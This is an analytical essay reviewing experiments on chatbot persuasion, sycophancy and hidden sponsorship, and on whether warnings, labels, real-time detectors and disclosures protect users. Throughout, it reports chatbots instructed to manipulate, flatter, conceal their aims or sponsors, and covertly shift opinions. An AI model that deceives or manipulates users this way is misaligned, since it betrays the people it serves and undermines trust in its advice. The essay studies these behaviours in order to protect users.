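The third-person effect is well established for older media, but its extension to chatbots is still an inference. None of the steering experiments described so far compared participants' estimates of a chatbot's influence on themselves and on others with its actual influence, though it would be easy to collect those estimates.

### Whether there is a pattern to spot

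Users could make up for much of this if steering had a recognizable style, but the largest experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive suggests that it looks like a well-informed answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, most of them instructed to persuade the person on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each persuading model one of eight strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between the people these models talked to and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

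The most successful strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that sound more like psychological manipulation did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, while each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

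When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes, so a user facing the information strategy would meet a new claim about every 22 seconds, and nine or ten of the claims would be false. A user would struggle to check claims at that rate while also arguing with the chatbot.

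Yet the false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model that keeps producing evidence eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material. A user who could spot every falsehood would be better informed, but the accurate claims might still move her toward the view the chatbot's operator wanted her to hold.

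These results come from political arguments, not shopping, and they show the effect of information density more clearly than its size. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the true figure could be between 0.05 and 0.99. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, also note that people may not tolerate such demanding conversations outside an experiment. Shoppers might, since they have come for information. The persuasive chatbot in the e-book shop wrote more about sponsored books, and probably few customers found it odd to read more about a book they were considering.

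Familiar manipulative tactics also don't reliably show that a chatbot is succeeding in influencing someone. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, a chatbot instructed to manipulate users used such tactics more than three times as often as one given only a goal, but it was no better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. In finance and health, it did better on some measures but not others. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging opponents and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more.

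Fear and guilt may appear in failed conversations because people see through them, or because models use them as a last resort on users who are already resisting. In the second case, the tactics would not have caused the failure. Only an experiment that assigned the tactics at random could distinguish between these explanations.

In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues' study of everyday advice, GPT-4o produced nine scores from the transcripts. These scores were at best weakly related to how much people's beliefs changed.

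| What the score measures | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of the last three | −0.021 |
| Lying | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, as found in courtroom talk | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, as found in film dialogue | −0.022 |

The only statistically significant correlation, 0.137, was for overall persuasiveness, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief shift. With 1,035 conversations, a correlation of about 0.06 would have been significant, so the study was large enough to rule out all but a very weak link between GPT-4o's scores and belief shift. It doesn't rule out a link between belief shift and manipulation itself, which a human judge might recognize better than GPT-4o did. The measure of belief shift also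 counted movement in either direction, including away from the direction the chatbot was steering.

Other parts of the transcripts may help predict how a person's belief will shift. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final belief, the predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, which is much better than any of the detectors did. However, the models also knew where each person had started, and someone who begins at 95 out of 100 has little room to rise. They could also read the person's replies, which may have shown that she was being persuaded. These clues are less useful to the person in the conversation than to an outsider with the transcript, because she would have to notice that she was being persuaded and then treat that as a reason for suspicion.

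### Users who test for flattery

Some users do notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written in the second half of 2025. Many users complained that answers began with stock praise, and some had devised tests. One gave the chatbot deliberately weak business ideas, and it backed every one. Another pretended to be a different person. Others gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or reworded a question to see whether the answer would reverse.

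This is evidence that ordinary people can detect sycophancy, and it agrees with Jurafsky's remark that users know about it. It can't show how many do, because the researchers collected the posts by searching for words related to flattery, and people who had noticed nothing had nothing to post. These users also mostly caught conspicuous sycophancy, such as a chatbot calling a routine question beautiful. Some of them didn't mind it. Noshin and colleagues found that some people coping with trauma or isolation sought affirmation, so a user who doesn't object may still have noticed.

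The tests are well designed. Each changes something that shouldn't matter, such as who seems to be asking, and checks whether the answer changes too. Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 quarrels to each version of their chatbot twice, once from either side. The baseline version told both parties that they were not at fault in about a quarter of cases. A user who tried such a test by describing a quarrel with her sister, then describing it again as if she were the sister, would therefore catch an ordinary chatbot contradicting itself perhaps one time in four. Sometimes nobody is to blame, so clearing both sides is not always flattery. But if the chatbot blames the same sister both times, the user has learned that its verdict did not simply depend on who was asking.

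The same tests could mislead her about a sponsor. Pretending to be somebody else exposes sycophancy because sycophantic answers change with the user. But an assistant with instructions to sell brand A may recommend it to her, to her imaginary brother, and to her again the next morning, because those instructions don't depend on who is asking. To someone checking for flattery, that consistency will look like a good sign.

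## Whether warnings and disclosures reduce a chatbot's influence

Users who can't detect a sponsor by testing a chatbot might still protect themselves if told about it. The attempts described so far had little success. A "Sponsored" label made no clear difference to which books people chose, and investors followed a bank's chatbot even when they knew the bank had an interest in their choice. Several other notices that researchers tested in 2026 had much more varied results.

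### Telling people the chatbot's aim

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of identity disclosure with an intent disclosure, a notice of what the chatbot was trying to achieve.

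Researchers had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, and introduced the conversation as outreach by a campaign for that policy. The chatbot was told to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide this aim. About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card stating that they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. For the rest, the card also disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and its orders not to mention them. Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before they could move past a card.

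Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the identity disclosure and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The identity disclosure gave people almost no new information, because 98% of those who saw no notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Three in ten people in that group remembered seeing an AI label, without being shown a notice.

Not everyone took in the intent disclosure. About 79% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards, and 1.4% of the identity group wrongly remembered one. If it affected only those who remembered it, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate its effect on them as

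6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

where 6.66 is the average difference between the two groups and 0.777 is the difference in the share who remembered. However, a notice can also influence people who later forget it, in which case 8.6 is too high.

People who had read about the chatbot's aim said they argued back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed in the chat, compared with about 7% in the other groups. They were not measurably angrier, but they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has good reason not to disclose its chatbot's aim voluntarily.

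The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered. Some people may have become wary because they knew the chatbot's position, and others because they learned it had been told to hide its aim. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

### Labels that warn of flattery

A notice had much less effect when the chatbot flattered people instead of arguing with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI and had no detectable effect. The second added that the chatbot might "agree with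 and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two sycophancy labels in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the judgements about the quarrel.

| Outcome | Warning of sycophancy | Warning of sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
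| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Sense of having been in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

People who saw these labels thought less of the chatbot but came to much the same conclusions about their quarrels. The labels may still have helped slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and three of the four intervals in the last two rows include a benefit of that size. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery still influenced them.

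### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

Warnings can also come from a separate program that reads the conversation as it happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built one with an animated dog that barks at suspicious messages. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Ten of its 28 replies followed a script for manipulating the user, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming human memories. After each of these replies, the participant chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. In one, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its rival.

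Some participants read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and some of these also practiced by writing a manipulative message. Others got no briefing but saw a warning whenever the program detected a tactic. Some of them could dismiss the warning, while others had to write a reply before continuing. Everyone could flag messages they found manipulative.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered suggestions | Flagged the manipulative messages |
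|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance. Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Requiring a reply had no detectable benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may use up the attention people need to scrutinize the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

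Briefings lowered compliance by about 12 percentage points, two thirds as much as the dismissable warning did, but groups of 30 are too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance (p = 0.073). The result therefore does not show that briefings are ineffective. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants did not have to pay for the hotel.

### Explaining each tactic

The largest reduction came from an interface called DISARM, which names the chatbot's tactics and explains what they may be for. Smith, Rogers and colleagues tested it in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) by adapting the hidden-incentive chatbot from Shen and colleagues' study. The 488 participants asked for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might encourage someone who asked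 about managing money to take big risks.

About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under the replies in which it had used a tactic. Each tag labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be influencing them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

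Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 ≈ 78%

Two features of the experiment probably made DISARM look more effective than it would be in practice. The tags were based on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real user's software couldn't access. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs at all. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, which a shop's chatbot might not have. Someone who pushed back after reading a tag therefore faced less pressure from then on.

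### Recognition without resistance, and resistance without recognition

People can know about an influence and still give in to it. Those who saw the sycophancy labels trusted the chatbot less but didn't clearly change their view of the quarrel. In the Watchdog experiment, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories and feelings more often than any other tactic, 14% of the time, yet they followed the suggestions that came with those claims 73% of the time. Participants who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but were no less likely to follow the suggestions the chatbot steered them toward. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which shoppers correctly identified that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the promoted product, though some may have chosen it because they liked it.

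By contrast, people who received the dismissable warnings followed fewer steered suggestions than people without help, but they flagged hardly any more messages and afterwards rated the amount of manipulation no higher. The flags may understate what they noticed, because people have little reason to flag a message they have just been warned about. That doesn't explain the ratings, although the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable.

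Much of the resistance to DISARM's chatbot was also silent. In 40.5% of their messages, participants carried on with the conversation or gave a brief reply. They confronted the chatbot about its motives or tactics in only 4.6%, and argued with what it said about six times as often as that. Yet their beliefs moved far less than those of people without DISARM. A company would therefore learn little about whether its chatbot was influencing customers from how often they complained of manipulation.

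### Why some notices worked better than others

More specific notices might work better, since the intent disclosure named the exact position the chatbot would argue for, while the sycophancy labels warned only that it might agree too readily. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning can also help. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read that language models can have motives besides accuracy and may present one side of an issue selectively. All participants then discussed a political topic with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which usually argued against their view.

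The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each estimate could be wrong by more than three points, so the specific warning may still have a modest advantage.

The 48% figure is also uncertain because it depends on how the results are pooled. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then pooled those percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, which is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average.

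Timing doesn't explain the differences well either. The intent disclosure and Orchinik and Rand's warnings worked even though people read them before the conversation began, while the sycophancy labels stayed on the screen throughout and had little effect. The Watchdog experiment compared early and late warnings directly. Its dismissable warning did somewhat better than the briefings, but the difference was not significant.

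The sycophancy labels may simply have been too weak. DISARM reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and belief shift by 0.50. The intent disclosure raised people's sense that the chatbot was manipulating them by 0.36 and reduced persuasion by 0.25. In both cases, the effect on people's beliefs was 60 to 70% as large as the effect on their opinion of the chatbot. The plainer sycophancy label reduced moral trust by only 0.18. At the same ratio, its effect on people's judgements of their quarrels would be between

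0.18 · 0.6 ≈ 0.11 and 0.18 · 0.7 ≈ 0.13

standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of the actual results. This is a rough comparison, since the experiments measured different opinions and beliefs. But it suggests that a more forceful notice about flattery, such as a card that people have to read first, is worth testing before anyone concludes that flattery is immune to warnings.

Whether a notice works may also depend on whether the user can think of a counterargument. Most people have heard something against a tax or housing policy, and the intent disclosure made them look for flaws in what the chatbot said. DISARM users who argued with the chatbot's claims more often also moved less towards its goal. But nobody assigned people to argue back, and those who did may have been harder to persuade from the start. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring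 attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the resistance. The idea fits the failure of the "Sponsored" label, because a reader has no counterargument to praise for a novel she hasn't read. It also fits the results for the sycophancy labels, because a user would have to argue against herself to dispute flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their labels did not affect how understood, validated and cared for people felt. They also cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which found that flattery can influence people who know it is insincere. However, the chatbot in the DISARM experiment also used flattery and other emotional pressure, and explanations greatly reduced its influence. It may matter more that DISARM's chatbot was pushing people towards a belief they mostly didn't hold, while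 the sycophantic one confirmed what they already wanted to think. After a warning, a person can resist DISARM's chatbot by keeping her old opinion, but she has to give up an opinion to resist the sycophantic one.

Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change her mind may want to show that it failed. This could have inflated the results for the intent disclosure and DISARM, which both relied on people rating their own opinions, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants could also have guessed the expected answer from the sycophancy labels, and they didn't give it, though conceding a quarrel is harder than changing a rating on tax policy. The Watchdog experiment recorded choices as well as opinions, and Orchinik and Rand included a decision about which charity should receive $100.

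The survey setting can also exaggerate how far a chatbot moves people who get no warning. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot that argued against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation in a survey shifted attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The survey setting is only one possible cause of the difference, because the covert chatbot also had to wait for openings. All the experiments with notices measured beliefs or choices in the same session as the conversation, so they can't show whether a warning prevents lasting changes or only ones that would soon have faded.

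### Short lessons in AI literacy

A lesson about chatbots in general could help people even when a chatbot's operator discloses nothing because, unlike a notice about a particular chatbot, it doesn't require anyone to know what that chatbot is doing.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which players act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and pick the replies that people would rate highly, and they learn how a model can become biased or persuasive. The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and prioritized some as "Featured".

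The game reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, which is not the same as persuading 42% fewer people. If half of the people without the lesson gave in, their odds would be 1, and the odds for those who played the game would be 0.58. The share of players who gave in would then be

0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 37%

The game probably helped, but the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

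Lessons aimed at sycophancy have been less successful. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items for surviving an emergency, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o, and revise it. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism and evidence. The other group got general tips on writing requests.

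After users had the lesson on sycophancy, the chatbot was less likely to rank their wrong choices in the same positions as they had. But it still repeated about as many of those choices, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. Both groups had watched the introductory video, so the experiment can't show whether the video helped. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

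A lesson can also make people stricter without making them much better judges. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a brief workshop for middle-school pupils who used a chatbot to solve science problems. Afterwards, they accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than other pupils. But they were only slightly better overall at telling vague prompts from precise ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

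### The risk of blanket distrust

None of these studies tested the same warning on an honest chatbot. The chatbots all had instructions to persuade, flatter or manipulate, so any loss of influence looked like protection. A warning that makes people ignore bad advice may also make them ignore good advice.

Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment shows how costly this could be. The share of investors who chose the better provider was 64% without advice, 87% when a chatbot promoted it and 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Suppose a warning removes half of the chatbot's influence in both cases, so that the last two figures become 75.5% and 49%. If one chatbot in 20 promotes the worse provider and all of them carry the warning, the share of investors who choose well will be

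0.95 · 0.87 + 0.05 · 0.34 ≈ 84% without the warning

0.95 · 0.755 + 0.05 · 0.49 ≈ 74% with the warning

The warning would help investors with a bad chatbot but harm many more with a good one. On these numbers, putting it on every chatbot would do more good than harm only if more than 43% of them promoted the worse provider. If it appeared only on the bad ones, about 85% of investors would choose well.

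*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar trade-off when people searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

Evidence on whether warnings also make people dismiss good advice is limited and mixed. Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which they take as a sign that the protection was specific to persuasion. But people may keep their general opinion of AI and still dismiss good advice from a particular chatbot. In the DISARM experiment, people's belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the explanations. Smith and colleagues measured this belief after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the result reflects what people concluded from the whole experience.

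In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot came closest to honest persuasion when it asked for donations to Save the Children. Fewer people donated after playing the game, although the drop for this appeal alone may have been due to chance. Players who did donate gave more on average than donors who had watched the video, while players who paid the chatbot with no cause gave less. Fan and colleagues think this shows that players responded differently to ethical and dubious requests. But the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused.

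The Watchdog program also raised about four false alarms per person in the group that could dismiss its warnings. Human reviewers found manipulation in only about 2% of the replies that were supposed to be neutral, so most of these alarms were mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only for the steered decisions, but people also made some choices after neutral replies. Comparing how often they followed harmless suggestions with and without an alarm would give an early indication of how much good advice they were rejecting.

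Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about misinformation tactics in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence concerns posts and articles, whereas a chatbot user may have to pick out a few manipulative remarks from a long and mostly useful conversation.

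### An experiment with an honest chatbot

The fund task would suit a direct test because one provider is always better for a given investor. Researchers could give some people a chatbot instructed to promote the worse provider and others a chatbot with no such instructions. They would then randomly assign each person no notice, a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's, or a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to promote a particular provider. For people using the chatbot without those instructions, the last notice would be false, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

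The main result would be how much each notice reduced people's reliance on bad advice, minus how much it reduced their reliance on good advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between these two effects, each of the six groups needs about

n ≈ 32 · p · (1 − p) / δ²

people, where p is the share who follow the advice. If p is about 75% and δ is ten percentage points, that is 600 people per group, or 3,600 in all, somewhat more than the 3,208 in Orchinik and Rand's two experiments.

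The researchers should ask only half of the participants whether they noticed any steering, since the question can make people suspicious. A month later, they could invite everyone to a seemingly unrelated survey and give them a similar choice. People would then have less reason to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the results would show whether the warning's effect lasted.

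Warnings about flattery need a separate test. Researchers could collect quarrels that impartial readers have already judged, then add a sycophancy warning to a chatbot that takes the user's side only when those readers did. If the warning made people apologize when they had done nothing wrong, it would cause a harm that experiments with only sycophantic chatbots can't detect.

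## What a disclosure of a chatbot's incentives would have to contain

The experiments on warnings tested whole notices, so they can't show which facts a notice needs. One way to work that out is to ask what a user could do with each fact. A user could act on all the facts below, but the evidence that people would use them well is much stronger for some than for others.

### Who gains, and how

A user who learns that a travel company profits from its assistant still needs to know how. If the company earns the same commission on every flight, it has no reason to prefer one airline, but it does have reason to sell her a flight when she would be better off on the train. If only one airline pays, she should compare that airline's fares with other airlines' fares. And if the company earns money whenever she sees an advertisement, she should be wary of answers that invite another question.

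A useful disclosure would name the payer, the product and the amount. Goldman counted an expert's interests among the easier things for a novice to discover, but knowing about them only vaguely seems to do little good. Investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment knew that a bank had a stake in their choice but not which provider earned the bank a bonus, and this knowledge made no detectable difference to them.

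### The outcome sought in this conversation

A sponsor's name doesn't reveal what the sponsor wants. An energy company might pay for an assistant that sells boilers, defends the company's record on pollution, or just explains bills. A user who knows the assistant's purpose can prepare objections or look up the other side.

The evidence is strongest for disclosing a chatbot's position and instructions, because doing so halved a campaign chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such notices work when they tell people something new about a persuader's intent. If that is right, a notice that a chatbot is meant to sell cars would change little on a carmaker's own website but could change a lot in a general assistant.

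### The operator's instructions

An operator could quote the relevant lines of its system prompt instead of describing them, because one description can fit very different instructions. For example, "We highlight partner offers" is a fair summary of both an instruction to mention a partner's flight and an instruction to dwell on the rivals' faults.

Users especially need to know about any order to conceal a sponsorship, because it changes what the chatbot's silence is worth. Consider a user who thinks there is a 5% chance that her assistant has a sponsor, and who gets a recommendation that mentions none. If sponsored assistants leave out the sponsorship 65% of the time, as the models in Wu and colleagues' tests did on average, her estimate should fall to

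0.05 · 0.65 / (0.05 · 0.65 + 0.95) ≈ 3.3%

If sponsored assistants always hide their sponsorship, silence about it is no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 5%. A denial would also be no evidence if every sponsored assistant had been told to deny it.

Nobody seems to have tested quoted instructions separately from the rest of a notice. Operators can also fairly object that a system prompt may contain security measures or trade secrets, but they could show users only the lines about promotion and concealment and give the whole prompt to an auditor. The disclosure would also have to cover the chatbot's tools, since a shop could keep any bias out of the prompt but have the chatbot search a product list sorted by commission.

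### What training rewarded

A company can't quote what a model learned in training the way it can quote a system prompt, but it can disclose what it rewarded, such as paid raters' preferences, users' thumbs-up ratings or conversation length. A user who knows that a chatbot learned from people's approval has a reason to leave her own opinion out of her question.

There is little evidence for this item. Labels that warned of sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less but did not clearly change their conclusions about their quarrels, and the labels did not mention training. Knowing what a developer rewarded also does not reliably show how the chatbot will behave. Raters who try to reward accuracy may favour answers that sound sure, so a developer could describe its method honestly and still have an overconfident chatbot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models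 should behave and acknowledges that a model might pursue the wrong objective.

### The size of the tilt

A chatbot with a sponsor, a sales target and instructions to meet that target can still be worth consulting, depending on how often the sponsorship changes its advice.

Some assumed numbers show why. Let an honest recommendation be the best choice for the user 70% of the time, a sponsor-driven one 20% of the time, and the user's own unaided pick 50% of the time. If a share s of the recommendations are sponsor-driven, the advice is right with probability

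0.70 · (1 − s) + 0.20 · s = 0.70 − 0.50 · s

When 10% of the recommendations are sponsor-driven, the advice is right 65% of the time, and she should follow it. When 60% are, it is right 40% of the time, and she would do better alone. The two options are equally good when

s = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 40%

The label "may contain sponsored suggestions" is true both of an assistant whose advice a user should follow and of one whose advice she should ignore. If she meets the two equally often and always follows their advice, she will choose well 52.5% of the time. If the label leads her to ignore both, that falls to 50%. A notice stating what share of suggestions are sponsored would let her follow only the better assistant and choose well 57.5% of the time.

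Marking each sponsor-driven recommendation would be better still. The user could then follow the honest advice from both assistants and use her own judgement for the rest, and would choose well 63% of the time. An operator could try to do this by running each question again without the sales instructions and flagging any answer that changed. But chatbots often answer the same question differently anyway, so some flags would be false alarms.

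The break-even share also depends on the user. It is 20% for someone who picks the best product 60% of the time unaided, and 80% for someone who does so only 30% of the time. A novice can therefore benefit from an assistant that an expert should ignore, which is a reason to publish the share itself and not just a pass-or-fail result.

An auditor could measure how much an operator's instructions tilt an assistant's recommendations by asking it the same questions with and without those instructions. If the sponsor's brand gets 60% of the recommendations with the instructions and 20% without them, the instructions have redirected at least 40% of the recommendations. The estimate needs a fair number of trials, because with 100 conversations, as in each cell of Wu and colleagues' tests, a share near 50% could be wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction. With 400 conversations,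 the margin falls to about five points.

A single average may also be wrong for nearly everybody. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored ticket 74% of the time to customers who seemed wealthy and 27% of the time to those who seemed poor. Under the accuracy figures assumed above, wealthy customers should ignore such an assistant and poorer ones should follow it, but a published average of about 50% would lead both groups to ignore it. The notice should also state how much the steering costs customers, because recommending a flight that is £5 more expensive and recommending one at twice the price each count as one bad recommendation.

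### An experiment with disclosed accuracy

The closest evidence that people can use such a number comes from an experiment on lie detection, which concerned an adviser's competence and involved no sponsor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Each participant guessed who was genuine in five transcripts. They then saw guesses from an AI, GPT-4, and could keep their own answer or take the AI's.

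The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned its score before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Score disclosed? | Switched to the AI's guess | Final answers right | Change from own first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
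| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

Without the score, people relied about equally on all three versions of the AI, expecting each to be right about 60% of the time whatever its real accuracy. When they learned that a version was right only 20% of the time, they switched to its answers less often and no longer did worse than they had on their own.

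That result is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups with the worst AI ended up almost the same, at 26% and 25%. The group that didn't know the score happened to guess better at the start, so it had more right answers to lose.

Disclosure also failed to help people make full use of good advice. Participants who knew that the AI was right three times in five could have scored 60% by copying it, but they switched in only 23% of cases and scored 46%. A user needs to know her own accuracy as well as the chatbot's to apply the break-even calculation, and people who worked on these transcripts badly overrated theirs. They had guessed right about 37% of the time by themselves, but on average they put their chance of being right at around 60%.

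Bhattacharya and colleagues could also give a score for the exact five transcripts a participant was working on. A real notice would have to rely on past questions, which may be easier or harder than the one the user is about to ask.

### What the system knows about the user

A chatbot can use what it knows about a user to help her or to find out what will sway her. If she knows what information it has, she can ask again without that information and see whether the answer changes.

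Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied an extreme case. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

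Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, their ratings fell and the gap between the two versions shrank to 0.33 points, but the study found no matching fall in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings, and a sample of 24 people is too small for a firm conclusion.

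Knowing about the sensing didn't help participants see its effects. One of them said, "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

A preliminary test suggests that users would also need to know what the operator has told the model to do with the measurements, which the notice had left out. Four judges compared replies that the model wrote with and without the data, and with and without an instruction to use it. They recognised a reply as adapted to the person's emotions in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the data and the instruction, but in only 2.8% when it had the data alone. A notice that a headset measures heart rate would be true in both cases.

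Wei and colleagues propose an indicator that shows when such data are in use, a log for auditors, and a mode that removes both the data and the instructions. I think this mode would help users most, because they could compare the answers they get with it on and off. Ordinary chatbots could offer the same switch for purchase history or the memory of past conversations.

### Who checked, and with what access

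Without an outside check, readers have only the company's word for these statements. Naming an auditor helps only if the notice also says what the auditor had access to. Someone who can only chat with the assistant can't measure the bias from the operator's instructions by running it without them, or confirm who profits by reading the commission agreements. The notice should also say who paid for the audit, when it was done, and which version of the assistant it covered, because an operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

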